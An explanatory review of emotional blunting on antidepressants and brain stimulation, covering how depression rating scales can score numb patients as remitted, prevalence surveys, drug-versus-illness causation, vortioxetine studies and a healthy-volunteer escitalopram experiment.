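# Emotional blunting under antidepressants and brain stimulation, and what it shows about optimizing measured feeling

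## Antidepressants, brain stimulation and the scales that score them

Emotional blunting is a felt reduction in the strength and range of a person's emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. Many people who take antidepressants report it, including some whose treatment has worked by the usual measures. For example, a woman's depression score might drop into the normal range after some months on a common antidepressant. She sleeps and works again, and she no longer wakes up dreading the day. But she cannot cry at her father's funeral, and when she holds her sister's new baby a few weeks later, she feels very little.

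She is a composite, but clinicians have seen each feature of her case. The review *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs frequently used in the treatment of bipolar disorders* cites a report on seven patients who suddenly became unable to cry while taking antidepressants, and *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* lists indifference to events and people that should matter among patients' complaints. Her score is better, but it is less clear that her life is. The question is when a fall in reported distress is good evidence of a better life. The same question arises for brain implants whose voltage a doctor can turn up, and for AI systems that companies build to lift people's mood.

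### Depression and two ways of treating it

Clinicians diagnose major depressive disorder from symptoms, since no blood test or scan can confirm it. Under DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, a patient needs at least five symptoms, including either depressed mood or a loss of interest and pleasure. A person can therefore qualify without being especially sad, and flatness of feeling can be part of the illness before any treatment begins. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment of depression* (2025) describes patients as typically having these symptoms for much of the day, almost every day, for at least two weeks, along with distress and real trouble at work or at home. About 280 million people have the condition, and up to two thirds of patients do not reach remission on the first drug they try.

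Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are the most widely prescribed antidepressants. Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to one another, then normally pump it back in. An SSRI blocks the pump, so more serotonin stays in the gap between the cells. A related class, the SNRIs, also does this for noradrenaline. Relief usually takes four to six weeks, and what happens in the meantime is less settled. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, cites experiments in which healthy volunteers who took an SSRI for a short time showed weaker brain responses to both rewarding and unpleasant stimuli. In depressed patients, scans showed that an exaggerated response to negative stimuli decreased in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threat, often before the patients felt any better. A drug with both effects could plausibly relieve negative affect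 (unpleasant feeling such as sadness, fear or anger) but also reduce pleasure somewhat. Other experiments look for this effect in behaviour by measuring reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly a person's choices follow the rewards and punishments they have received.

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin leads with electrodes in a chosen brain region and connects them to an implanted pulse generator, which delivers small electrical pulses. DBS is still experimental for depression, and researchers try it mostly in people who haven't improved after several other treatments. Two targets come up repeatedly below: the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward and motivation, and the subcallosal cingulate, a region near the midline at the front of the brain that researchers have linked to sadness. Voltage is the equivalent of a pill's dose in milligrams. In the trial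 described in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023), nine of the ten participants started at 3.5 volts, and the study psychiatrist could change the setting in steps of half a volt. This kind of stimulation runs until someone changes it, whereas a closed-loop device switches itself on or adjusts itself when it detects a chosen brain signal.

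### What the scales count

A rating scale turns a patient's symptoms into one number. The rater picks the description that fits best for each item on a fixed list, then adds up the points.

Max Hamilton published the oldest of the scales discussed here in 1960. In its standard 17-item version, the HDRS-17, a clinician interviews the patient for 20 to 30 minutes about the past week. Nine items are scored from 0 to 4 and eight from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 52. For depressed mood, the University of Florida's *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011) gives 1 point if the patient mentions sadness or hopelessness only when asked, 2 if the patient brings it up unprompted, and 3 if it shows in the face, the voice or a tendency to weep. Hamilton designed the scale for inpatients, and it emphasizes physical symptoms, with three items on sleep and others on digestion, weight and libido.

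None of the Hamilton scale's 17 items concerns an inability to feel. The closest is "Work and activities", where a loss of interest scores 2 points. Weeping raises the score, so losing the ability to cry can lower a patient's score but not raise it. The University of Iowa's *The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* reproduces a longer form, in which item 19 covers feelings of unreality, a state that may be close to numbness. But clinicians should use item 19 and the three other extra items to sort patients into subtypes, and leave them out of the severity score.

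The *Montgomery and Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)* (1979) includes an item called "Inability to feel", the eighth of ten that a clinician rates from 0 to 6. A reduced ability to enjoy one's usual interests scores 2, and a loss of feeling for friends and acquaintances scores 4. A patient scores 6 if they are "emotionally paralyzed", unable to feel anger, grief or pleasure, with a complete or even painful failure to feel for close relatives. This closely matches severe emotional blunting, and it was on the scale years before SSRIs came into wide use.

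The other MADRS items don't count a loss of feeling as a symptom. On the item for reported sadness, a score of 0 means "Occasional sadness in keeping with the circumstances". A daughter who is briefly sad after a funeral and one who feels nothing both get this best possible score, so only item 8 distinguishes them.

In Health.mil's *PHQ-9* (2020), patients themselves mark how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the last two weeks, from "Not at all" (0) to "Nearly every day" (3). Only the first problem, little interest or pleasure in doing things, comes close to dulled feeling. The word "bothered" may also matter. A patient who has stopped caring that nothing interests her could truthfully circle 0, though patients may not read the question that way.

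| | HDRS-17 | MADRS | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Clinician | Clinician | Patient |
| Range | 0–52 | 0–60 | 0–27 |
| Item closest to dulled feeling | Work and activities (2 points for lost interest) | Inability to feel (up to 6 points) | Little interest or pleasure (up to 3 points) |
| Items on painful feeling, which would probably fall if all feeling dulled | Depressed mood, guilt, psychic anxiety (up to 12 points) | Apparent sadness, reported sadness, inner tension, pessimistic thoughts (up to 24 points) | Feeling down, feeling bad about oneself (up to 6 points) |
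| Usual cut-off for remission | 7 or less | Between 7 and 12 or less | 4 or less |

The table leaves out suicidal thoughts, which all three scales count, because numbness might plausibly push them in either direction.

On each scale, a general dulling of feeling can lower the score by more points than it can raise it. The woman at the funeral might get 2 points on the HDRS-17 for lost interest, 1 for reduced libido and 1 for low energy, for a total of 4, which is within the normal range. If she scored the full 6 on the MADRS for inability to feel (item 8) and 0 on everything else, her total of 6 would count as remission by even the strictest definition in use. Such a pure case is unlikely, since anyone that numb would probably also have trouble getting started in the morning, which is a separate item, but the looser cut-off of 10 leaves room for some points there. A researcher who looked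 at item 8 by itself would notice her numbness, but one who looked only at the total would not.

Researchers have other complaints about these scales. The review *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* calls for at least a complete overhaul of the scale's items.

### Response and remission

Trials usually use the score to define response and remission. Response is a fall of at least half, and remission is a fall to a fixed cutoff or lower. A patient whose HDRS-17 score falls from 24 to 12 has responded, but she is not in remission until it falls to 7. The MADRS cutoff varies more. Definitions range from 7 or less to 12 or less, according to the report of the *WISE-Therapy* trial, which used 7. Most of the studies in *Economic evaluation of interventions for treatment-resistant depression* that used the MADRS set the cutoff at 10. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray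 in Treatment-Resistant Depression* defines remission on the PHQ-9 as a score below 5, and response as a fall of at least half to a score below 10.

Remission is a more demanding goal than response. A task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology preferred it in *Report by the ACNP Task Force on response and remission in major depressive disorder* (2006), partly because response depends heavily on a starting score that clinicians often take only once. But a patient can be in remission on one scale and not on another. *Associations between commonly used patient-reported outcome tools in postpartum depression clinical practice* reports that, of 91 patients with postpartum depression who had reached remission on the HDRS-17, 22 had not reached it on the PHQ-9.

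### Blunting and the conditions it resembles

Emotional blunting is easily confused with several other states, and confusing them affects treatment. Anhedonia, a core symptom of depression, is a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest. A keen gardener with anhedonia no longer enjoys her garden but still cries at bad news, whereas with blunting she would stop crying too. Apathy is a lack of motivation or initiative. An apathetic man may enjoy dinner with his friends but never arrange one himself. Residual depression is what remains of the illness after partly successful treatment. A woman with residual depression might sleep and eat normally again but still feel low most days and blame herself for everything.

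De las Cuevas separates these states partly by their timing. Blunting often appears after a patient starts a drug or increases the dose, and it may ease when the dose is reduced, whereas residual depression may then get worse. Residual depression and anhedonia also usually distress patients, while blunting can be unwelcome, neutral or even a relief.

Emotional blunting, anhedonia, apathy and depression overlap more than the examples suggest. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* treats anhedonia as one aspect of blunting. Some researchers regard blunting itself as a residual symptom of depression that conventional scales do not measure and SSRIs often fail to relieve. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* presents this view but also notes that patients tend to blame the drug. *Distinguishing apathy from depression* cites an analysis in which the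 Hamilton depression items for interest, slowness, energy and insight correlated closely with scores on a separate apathy scale. Apathy alone can therefore make a patient look somewhat depressed on the Hamilton scale, while a patient who is active but numb can look well.

Researchers at Oxford built a 26-item patient questionnaire to measure blunting directly. It is now called the Oxford Depression Questionnaire (ODQ) and appears in older papers as the OQESA or OQuESA. Regulators do not ask for it. Estimates of how common blunting is, and how much of it comes from the drug, depend a good deal on the instrument and on whom researchers ask.

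### The score as a target

A depression score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, here the patient's recovery. It becomes an optimization target when people adjust something, such as a drug or a voltage, to change it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a school's exam results may be a fair sign of how much its pupils know, but if the head teacher's job depends on them, the teachers will drill past papers, and the results can rise without pupils learning more. Many targets are useful despite this tendency. The problem with a depression score is that recovery and a general dulling of emotion both lower the points for sadness, guilt and fear, so the total does not show which has happened.

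Medicine optimizes depression scores most plainly in drug development, because a drug that does not improve the score does not reach patients as an antidepressant. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018) lists the HDRS and the MADRS among the few primary endpoints (the main results used to judge a trial) that the agency has accepted for showing that an antidepressant works. The European Medicines Agency accepts the same two scales. It normally expects two randomized trials of around six weeks each, followed by a study of whether the benefit lasts, and it asks for response and remission rates as well as average scores.

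The rating scale also influences the choice of dose, because a dose again counts as working if it changes the score. Both agencies want companies to compare several fixed doses, and the European agency asks for the smallest dose that works and the dose that gives most of the benefit. Companies also record side effects, and the European agency tells them to watch for psychiatric ones in particular, such as anxiety, agitation, insomnia, dissociation and confusion. Emotional blunting is not listed, but the list is open-ended and a company could add it. The agency also encourages new measures that patients complete themselves, so the rules do not prevent a trial from counting numbness as a harm.

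Depression scores have less influence in the clinic, because a doctor can simply ask how life is going, but they still affect treatment. In STAR\*D, a large American study of successive treatments for depression, 3,671 outpatients began a first treatment. The investigators encouraged those who had not reached remission, or could not tolerate the drug, to move on to the next of up to four steps. *Acute and Longer-Term Outcomes in Depressed Outpatients Requiring One or Several Treatment Steps* defines remission as a questionnaire score equivalent to 7 or less on the HDRS-17. A patient who felt numb had therefore reached the goal if they scored in that range, and otherwise had a reason to try another treatment, whatever caused the numbness.

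Even a doctor who asks about blunting can misjudge its cause. De las Cuevas warns that if she takes the numbness for remaining depression, she may raise the dose or prolong the treatment, which is likely to make things worse if the drug is the cause. If she mistakes a symptom of the illness for a side effect, she may cut the dose of a drug that was preventing a relapse.

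## How common blunting is among patients, and whether the drug causes it

Much of the research on blunting grew out of interviews with 38 people in Oxfordshire, which Price, Cole and Goodwin published in 2009. They recruited through posters, family doctors and psychiatrists, and accepted only people who had taken an SSRI regularly and already blamed it for unwelcome changes in their emotions. The interviews are a good record of what patients mean when they say their feelings have gone flat, but a group selected this way can't show how common blunting is.

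Nearly all the participants said that pleasant feelings had weakened, and all of them said that unpleasant ones had. *Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes* (2009), the supplement to the study, quotes them and lists each person's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 63. One man with a score of 5, well inside the normal range, no longer felt any excitement before a holiday. A woman whose father had died cried, but not as she once would have, and she later wondered whether she had grieved enough. Another man was glad of the change. He compared depression to cycling over cobblestones and said the flattening cushioned the ride. One woman had a "wonderful relationship" with her son while taking fluoxetine, because she was less irritable, but she also slid further into debt without being able to worry about it.

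Participants had reasons for blaming the drug. Some had stopped taking it and felt their emotions come back, and others had noticed a difference when they changed dose or drug. Many said they noticed the flatness only as they recovered. Just over half had Beck scores in the minimal range. Five reported a diagnosis of anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder and none of depression, so leftover depression is an unlikely explanation for them. But some found the flatness so like depression that they wondered whether the medication had caused a form of it, and others couldn't tell what had changed them.

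The Oxford team turned the interview themes into statements for a questionnaire, the ODQ, and tried a draft on 11 of the participants. Patients rate each of its 26 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and a higher total means more blunting. The first 12 statements are about how the patient feels now. In the next 8, patients compare themselves with how they remember being before they fell ill. The last 6 are only for people on an antidepressant, who say whether they think the drug is changing their emotions and whether they have considered stopping it for that reason. Totals run from 26 to 130, but some researchers leave out the last 6 statements, which makes the range 20 to 100.

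Researchers also split the total into five domains: a general reduction in emotions, a reduction in positive emotions, detachment from other people, not caring, and the antidepressant as cause. One domain covers the loss of pleasant feelings, but none specifically covers the loss of unpleasant ones, which every interviewee reported. The ODQ therefore overlaps a good deal with anhedonia, and a patient can score quite high on it through symptoms that would also raise their score on any depression scale.

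### The Goodwin survey

Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017) made the first large count of blunting among patients in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*. In autumn 2010 they invited 7,966 people with depression from commercial internet panels in Canada, the United States and Britain, whose members had agreed to answer consumer and medical surveys. They recruited 854 who were taking an antidepressant, the number agreed with the survey company. All reported that a medical professional had diagnosed their depression, and all had been on the drug for at least two months. None was more than mildly depressed at the time of the survey, with scores of 12 or less on the depression half of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression scale (HAD), where 7 or less counted as remission.

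The team then excluded everyone who took more than one antidepressant. Of the 669 who remained, 310 (46%) reported at least mild blunting. The rate was 52% among men and 44% among women. About half of the 669 had been taking antidepressants for seven years or longer, so the results mostly reflect long-term treatment.

Rates were similar for the common drugs, ranging from 43% to 47% for citalopram, venlafaxine, fluoxetine, sertraline, paroxetine and escitalopram, each taken by between 53 and 127 patients. The rate was 33% for bupropion, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline but not serotonin, and 75% for duloxetine, an SNRI. But only 40 patients took bupropion, and the 13 who reported blunting were only about five fewer than expected at the overall rate. The excess on duloxetine, 27 of 36 patients compared with about 17 expected, is harder to attribute to chance. Yet venlafaxine, also an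 SNRI, had a rate of 46% among 105 patients. Goodwin and colleagues accept that they would need a much larger sample to compare drugs.

The screening question is a bigger problem. The team asked treated patients to what extent they had been experiencing "emotional effects of your antidepressant", such as feeling numbed, lacking positive or negative emotions, feeling detached and "just not caring". A patient who felt numb but blamed her illness should have answered "not at all", which would make the count too low. But a lack of negative emotions was among the examples, so a patient who was simply relieved to be less anxious might have answered "moderately", which would make the count too high. The question also presupposes that the drug is responsible, so the 46% can't be evidence that it is.

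Two of the four authors worked at a research institute of Servier, a French company that develops antidepressants, and Goodwin had been a consultant, adviser or speaker for Servier and several other drug companies. Servier had also paid for the 2009 interviews. A company with a new antidepressant to sell stands to gain if doctors worry about blunting on the old ones. But the team argued that blunting is partly a symptom of depression, which is a more cautious conclusion than one would expect given Servier's interest.

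Goodwin and colleagues also asked the 310 blunted patients how blunting affected their daily lives, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Of these, 114 patients (37%) chose a number below 5, 118 (38%) chose one above 5, and 78 (25%) chose exactly 5. Men gave slightly lower ratings than women on average (4.7 against 5.3), and patients with more severe blunting tended to rate its effect more negatively. A doctor who assumes that every blunted patient wants the blunting to end will often be wrong, though these ratings don't establish whether the patients who welcome it are better off.

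### Why the estimates differ

Most later surveys produced higher figures. De las Cuevas cites two by Read and colleagues, who found blunting in about 60% of 1,829 antidepressant users in New Zealand and in 71% of 953 people in an international survey. De las Cuevas warns that self-selection and faulty memory may inflate such numbers. People with blunted feelings have more reason than others to fill in a long questionnaire about the drugs' effects.

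Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues (2024), in *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting*, asked 3,376 Japanese patients on antidepressants about "emotional experiences in the last 6 weeks", without mentioning the drug in the main question. They gave nearly the same examples as Goodwin's team had used. Of these patients, 67% reported blunting, so the rate did not drop, as it should have if naming the drug had inflated the earlier count. The comparison is loose because the Japanese survey had no upper limit on how depressed a patient could be, but the result is what one would expect if many patients feel numb without blaming their antidepressant. Most cases were mild, and only 30% of the whole sample described their blunting as moderate or severe. About a third of those with blunting had not told their doctor, most often because they didn't know how to describe it or because the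 doctor hadn't asked.

Chadbunchachai, Vadhanavikkit and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, studied 106 patients at a Thai university hospital who were taking an antidepressant and were not severely depressed. In answer to a single yes-or-no question, 56% reported blunting. The rate was 45% among the half who were in remission on the HDRS-17 and 66% among the rest. The researchers also report a rate of 89%, based on an ODQ score of 26 or more, but this figure is best ignored. On the scoring they describe, 26 is the lowest possible total, so every patient would reach it. Since some did not, the researchers must have scored the items differently, and it is unclear what their cut-off means.

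In *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder*, Kwan, Fung and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate. They followed 87 patients who were starting a new drug because of blunting, and 92% of them scored 50 or more on the ODQ at the outset. This figure is a poor guide to patients in general, since psychiatrists had picked these patients for being blunted. The cut-off of 50 is also low enough to count many people who don't consider themselves blunted at all. In the Japanese survey, patients who said that they had never felt blunted had an average ODQ score of 49.8, and those who answered "almost none" averaged 66.

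| Survey | Who answered | What counted as blunting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues | 669 patients on one antidepressant, at most mildly depressed | At least mild "emotional effects" of the drug | 46% |
| Read and colleagues, New Zealand | 1,829 antidepressant users | Feeling emotionally numb | 60% |
| Read and colleagues, international | 953 antidepressant users | Blunting reported as an adverse effect | 71% |
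| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,376 patients on antidepressants, any severity | At least mild blunting in the last six weeks | 67% |
| Chadbunchachai and colleagues | 106 patients on antidepressants, none severely depressed | "Yes" to a single question | 56% |
| Kwan and colleagues | 87 patients starting a new drug for blunting | ODQ score of 50 or more | 92% |

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from differences in who was surveyed. Rates tend to be higher in more depressed samples, and recruiting volunteers or patients with a complaint raises them further. For patients whose treatment has largely worked, the most relevant figures are 46% in Goodwin's survey and 45% among the Thai patients in remission, although the second comes from only 53 people. Both figures include mild cases. If severity among recovered patients were distributed roughly as in Japan, perhaps one in five would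 have moderate or severe blunting.

### Side effect or remaining illness

These figures don't show whether the drug causes the blunting or it is left over from the illness, and both could be true, even in the same patient. Patients may notice a leftover symptom only once the sadness has gone, so it can look like a side effect.

One piece of evidence that the illness itself causes blunting is that blunting correlates with depression. Among the 310 blunted patients in Goodwin's survey, those with higher depression scores tended to be more blunted (r = 0.52, so depression scores account for about a quarter of the variation in blunting). In Japan, the correlation between blunting (ODQ) and depression (PHQ-9) scores was 0.67. Some of this correlation comes from overlap between the questionnaires, because a patient who has lost interest and pleasure scores points on both. In the Thai study, the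 PHQ-9 correlated most strongly with the ODQ domain for lost positive emotion (r = 0.57). A drug effect could also produce such a correlation, since doctors may give higher doses to sicker patients, and a patient numbed by a drug may score higher for depression because they no longer enjoy things.

Measurements from before treatment are better evidence of whether the drug causes blunting. *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline* (Ivashchenko, Grass and colleagues, 2026) reports ODQ scores for 133 suicidal adolescents admitted to a Moscow psychiatric hospital, most of whom had never taken an antidepressant. Their median score was 65 at the start and 38.5 after eight weeks on sertraline, while the typical dose rose from 25 to 100 milligrams a day. So these patients were already numb before they started sertraline, and they became less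 numb as the dose rose. However, the study had no comparison group, a third of the patients had dropped out by week eight, and some were also taking antipsychotics. Eight weeks is also too short to detect the flatness that many of the Oxford interviewees described developing later.

Randomized trials with a placebo group are better suited to separating the drug's effects from those of the illness. *Emotional blunting with bupropion and serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (2022) analyzes three such eight-week trials in outpatients with acute depression. Two, pooled, compared 378 patients on venlafaxine, 389 on bupropion and 383 on placebo, and the third compared 254 on escitalopram with 260 on bupropion. Ivashchenko and colleagues cite this analysis, which also covers only the early period, for the view that apathy in the first weeks of treatment may be a residual symptom.

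Patients more often blame the illness than the drug, at least when researchers don't select them for blaming the drug. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, surveyed 752 people in Brazil, Canada and Spain. All of them were on antidepressants and reported blunting, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common it is. Of these patients, 56% attributed it to their depression and 27% to both depression and drug. Only 6% of those in an acute episode and 10% of those in remission blamed the drug alone. But patients can't directly observe why they feel numb, and their answers depended on the question. In the last part of the ODQ, 45% of the same patients agreed that the antidepressant was keeping them from feeling their emotions in some way, about ten percentage points more than had earlier blamed the drug wholly or partly. And 39%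 had stopped the drug, or considered stopping it, because of its emotional effects.

The main survey evidence that antidepressants cause blunting comes from Goodwin's study, which compared treated patients with 150 people who had recovered from depression and stopped their antidepressants, on average more than two years earlier. Both groups answered the 20 ODQ statements that don't mention a drug. The team apparently scored each item from 0 to 4, so the totals are lower than in later studies. Among people whose depression scores were in the normal range (HAD of 7 or less), blunted patients on medication averaged 35.1 and recovered people averaged 25.7, with higher scores meaning more blunting.

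This comparison can't settle whether the drugs cause blunting, mainly because treated patients filled in the questionnaire only if they had already reported blunting, while all the recovered people filled it in. Selecting patients this way would make the treated group score higher even if the drugs didn't cause blunting. Had the team also given the questionnaire to the 359 treated patients who reported no blunting, the treated average would almost certainly have been lower, and possibly no higher than that of the recovered group.

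People who have managed without medication for two years probably also had a milder illness or a fuller recovery than people who still take it. Scores of 1 and 7 both count as normal, so the treated patients may have had more remaining symptoms than the recovered ones. On the other hand, people who couldn't stand the numbness may have quit their drug and left the treated group, which would make blunting look less common among treated patients. The survey had no group of depressed people who had taken no drug, so nobody can tell how much blunting the illness would have produced by itself.

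Nearly half of the gap between 35.1 and 25.7 came from the "general reduction" domain, which covers all emotions, and hardly any came from detachment. In Christensen's survey, patients in remission scored clearly lower than acutely ill patients on lost positive emotion (19.2 against 22.3) and on not caring (16.3 against 19.4), but only slightly lower on general reduction (17.7 against 18.7). If the illness were the main source of general reduction, it would probably ease more as the illness eased. A drug effect would explain the pattern, but so might patients' habits of answering or some more lasting trait. The survey also compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people over time.

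The Thai study raises the possibility of a third source, childhood experience, which preceded both the current episode and the current drug. Among patients in remission, ODQ totals did not correlate with depression scores, but those who recalled more emotional abuse in childhood scored higher on not caring (r = 0.30), and those who recalled more family support scored lower (r = −0.33). The correlations are weak, though, and Chadbunchachai and colleagues tested several dozen, so a few would probably have turned up by chance.

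Depression clearly causes a good deal of blunting on its own. Antidepressants probably add to it in some patients, particularly to the general dulling that persists after other symptoms have gone. Surveys can't show how much they add. Goodwin and colleagues proposed testing this by giving antidepressants to healthy volunteers, because any dulling in people who were never depressed can't be left over from depression.

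### Switching drugs and lowering the dose

If the drug causes the blunting, switching to another one should help. Most of the research on this concerns vortioxetine, an antidepressant made by Lundbeck. It blocks the serotonin pump, as SSRIs do, and also acts directly on several serotonin receptors. The hope is that these extra actions will raise dopamine, which some researchers suspect SSRIs suppress.

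The central study is *Effectiveness of Vortioxetine on Emotional Blunting in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* (Fagiolini, Florea and colleagues, 2021), known as COMPLETE. At 23 sites in France, Spain, Italy and Lithuania, doctors switched 150 patients directly to vortioxetine. All had improved only partly on an SSRI or SNRI, were still moderately to severely depressed, and reported blunting. Among the 143 patients analysed, the average ODQ score fell by 29.8 points from 89.4 over eight weeks, and half said at the end that they no longer felt blunted.

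Patients and doctors both knew what the drug was, and there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people who enter a study when their scores are high tend to score lower the next time. Depression also improved, with the average MADRS score falling by 13.8 points from 25.5 and 47% of patients reaching remission. Measured from the lowest possible score on each scale, blunting fell by about 47% and depression by about 54%. These percentages are a rough guide at best, but they don't suggest that vortioxetine reduced blunting more than relief from depression would. The team also adjusted for the change in depression, but this can't show what would have happened to similar patients who stayed on their old drug or switched to a different one.

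*Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial* (Sampson, Kavakbasi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in which every patient took vortioxetine and was randomly assigned to add either the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib or a placebo. Vortioxetine itself was therefore not compared with a placebo. Adding celecoxib didn't appear to help. Among the 88 patients with usable data, blunting fell by 9.4 points in eight weeks on the 20-to-100 version of the ODQ, about a third of the drop in COMPLETE. The developers of the ODQ had suggested that lost positive emotion and not caring might reflect the illness, while general reduction and detachment might reflect the drug. In PREDDICT, scores fell by 6.4 points on the first pair and 3.0 on the second. If the developers are right, most of the drop in blunting reflected an improvement in depression.

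Kwan's study in Hong Kong also had no control group. Over eight weeks, the average ODQ score fell from 77 to 66, and depression scores fell as well. At the end, 73% of patients were still above the ODQ cut-off of 50. The review *Individualized strategies for depression* favours vortioxetine but acknowledges that the studies behind the claim about blunting were neither randomized nor placebo-controlled.

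Lundbeck employed three of COMPLETE's four authors and announced the results itself (Nordic Life Science, *Lundbeck announces positive data from the COMPLETE study*). Its staff also co-wrote Christensen's survey, the Japanese survey (with staff of the drug company Takeda) and Christensen, Fagiolini and colleagues (2021), *Validation of the Oxford Depression Questionnaire*. A company that sells a proposed remedy for blunting has therefore helped measure how common blunting is, how much it matters and how large an improvement counts as meaningful. That is a good reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

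The case for bupropion rests on the low rate of blunting among 40 patients in Goodwin's survey and on the fact that the drug doesn't act on serotonin. No study discussed here switched patients with blunting from an SSRI to bupropion and compared them with patients who stayed on the SSRI.

Lowering the dose is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is even weaker. Fagiolini and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Sansone and Sansone, which says that higher doses of SSRIs are more likely to cause blunting. In some cases it clears up on a lower dose, and in others only after the patient stops the drug. The review *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care* reports that clinicians often consider a lower dose or a different drug when patients complain of blunting, but this doesn't show how well either change works. A proper test would randomly assign numb but otherwise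 well patients to a lower dose or their usual one, in identical capsules, and measure relapses as well as ODQ scores. Until someone runs such a trial, a doctor who lowers the dose can't know how likely it is to help, and there is some risk that the depression will return.

### Numbness after stopping

Some people report that they still felt numb after stopping the drug. Brugi, Budd and colleagues (2026), in *It's taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, interviewed ten people in Britain whose sexual problems had begun on an SSRI or SNRI and persisted for at least three months after they stopped. Emptiness or emotional numbness was a clear theme in seven interviews and a partial one in the other three. The researchers recruited through a patient association for this condition, so the interviews don't show how common the numbness is.

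Brugi and colleagues cite one estimate that 1 in 216 people prescribed such drugs develop lasting sexual dysfunction, and a systematic review that found the existing studies too weak to establish how common it is. There is no comparable figure for lasting emotional numbness. Its cause is also hard to establish, because depression often returns after people stop treatment and can itself make them numb. One of the Oxford interviewees said that she had never fully cared about things again in the ten years after she first stopped fluoxetine. But she was taking fluoxetine again by the time of the interview, and her Beck score of 36 was in the range for severe depression. Her account might describe a lasting effect of the drug, a current one, or depression.

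### Protection in illness, a burden in recovery

De las Cuevas argues that the value of blunting to a patient changes over time, so it can't be classed simply as a side effect or a benefit. In an acute episode, weaker emotions can protect someone from unbearable distress and let them function. After months or years of remission, the same dulling may cut them off from their family and their sense of who they are. On this view, the right response depends on the stage of treatment and what the patient wants. A doctor might leave the prescription unchanged in the first months and discuss a careful withdrawal years later, when the patient is taking the drug mainly as a precaution.

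The Oxford interviews support the idea that blunting protects people while they are ill and burdens them once they are well. Many participants were grateful for the flattening at first but came to resent it as they recovered. Goodwin's survey fits less well, because the patients with the most remaining depression should have liked their blunting best, but they tended to judge it more negatively. The 65 patients with the most negative verdicts averaged 9.5 on the HAD depression scale, while the 83 with the most positive averaged 6.4. Nor did patients judge their blunting more harshly the longer they had been on treatment.

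This objection is not decisive. The survey left out everyone who was more than mildly depressed, the people whom numbness might protect most. Patients who were more depressed also had heavier blunting, which may be why they disliked it. Low mood may also make a person see everything more negatively, including their treatment.

In the Japanese survey, 65% of patients with blunting rated their distress at 6 or more out of 10. This looks like stronger evidence that patients mind blunting, but the scale ran from "not painful" to "very painful", so patients who were glad of the numbness could not say so. De las Cuevas claims that a patient's view of blunting changes between illness and recovery, and all these surveys questioned each patient only once. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask the same patients the same questions from the worst weeks of an episode into years of maintenance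 treatment.

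## Escitalopram given to people without depression

Several groups have given antidepressants to healthy volunteers, as Goodwin's team proposed. Recovered patients would be a poor substitute, even off medication. McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010), in *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, cite their own earlier finding that such patients still responded weakly to chocolate in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. They add that people may find mild blunting hard to notice or describe, which is a reason to measure behaviour and brain activity as well as asking people how they feel.

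Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, tested 66 healthy people in Copenhagen, mostly in their twenties. For at least 21 days, and 26 on average, 32 of them took the SSRI escitalopram and 34 took a placebo in identical capsules. The escitalopram dose was 20 milligrams a day after the first three days. A staff member with no other role in the study assigned people so that the groups matched in age, sex and IQ. Blood tests confirmed that the escitalopram group took the drug.

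Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking escitalopram, but the volunteers could partly guess. At the end, 53% of the escitalopram group thought they had taken the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group. Langley and colleagues point out that 53% is chance level, but the difference between the groups matters more, because people who think they are on an antidepressant may expect to feel different. That expectation would probably affect questionnaire answers more than choices in a learning task.

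### The reversal task

In the main task, a volunteer sees two coloured patterns on a touchscreen and touches one. The word "CORRECT" or "WRONG" then appears, with a high or low tone. One pattern is marked "CORRECT" on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, so the volunteer has to work out which is better and keep choosing it despite an occasional "WRONG". After 40 of the 80 trials, the odds swap, and the volunteer has to learn to choose the other pattern.

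The groups did about equally well on the usual measures. The escitalopram group made slightly more errors on average, both before the swap (2.3 versus 0.9) and after it (6.9 versus 5.8), but neither difference was significant.

Langley's team then fitted a computational model to the sequence of choices. In models of this kind, a person keeps a running value, Q, for each pattern and adjusts it after every outcome. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. With a learning rate of 0.3, for example, a value of 0.5 moves 30% of the way towards 1 after "CORRECT" and ends at 0.65. The model has separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and a "stickiness" term for the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome. Leaving stickiness aside, the probability of choosing pattern A over pattern B is

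P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(QA − QB)))

where b is reinforcement sensitivity. If b is 0, the person chooses at random, however far apart the two values are. If b is very large, they almost always choose the pattern with the higher value.

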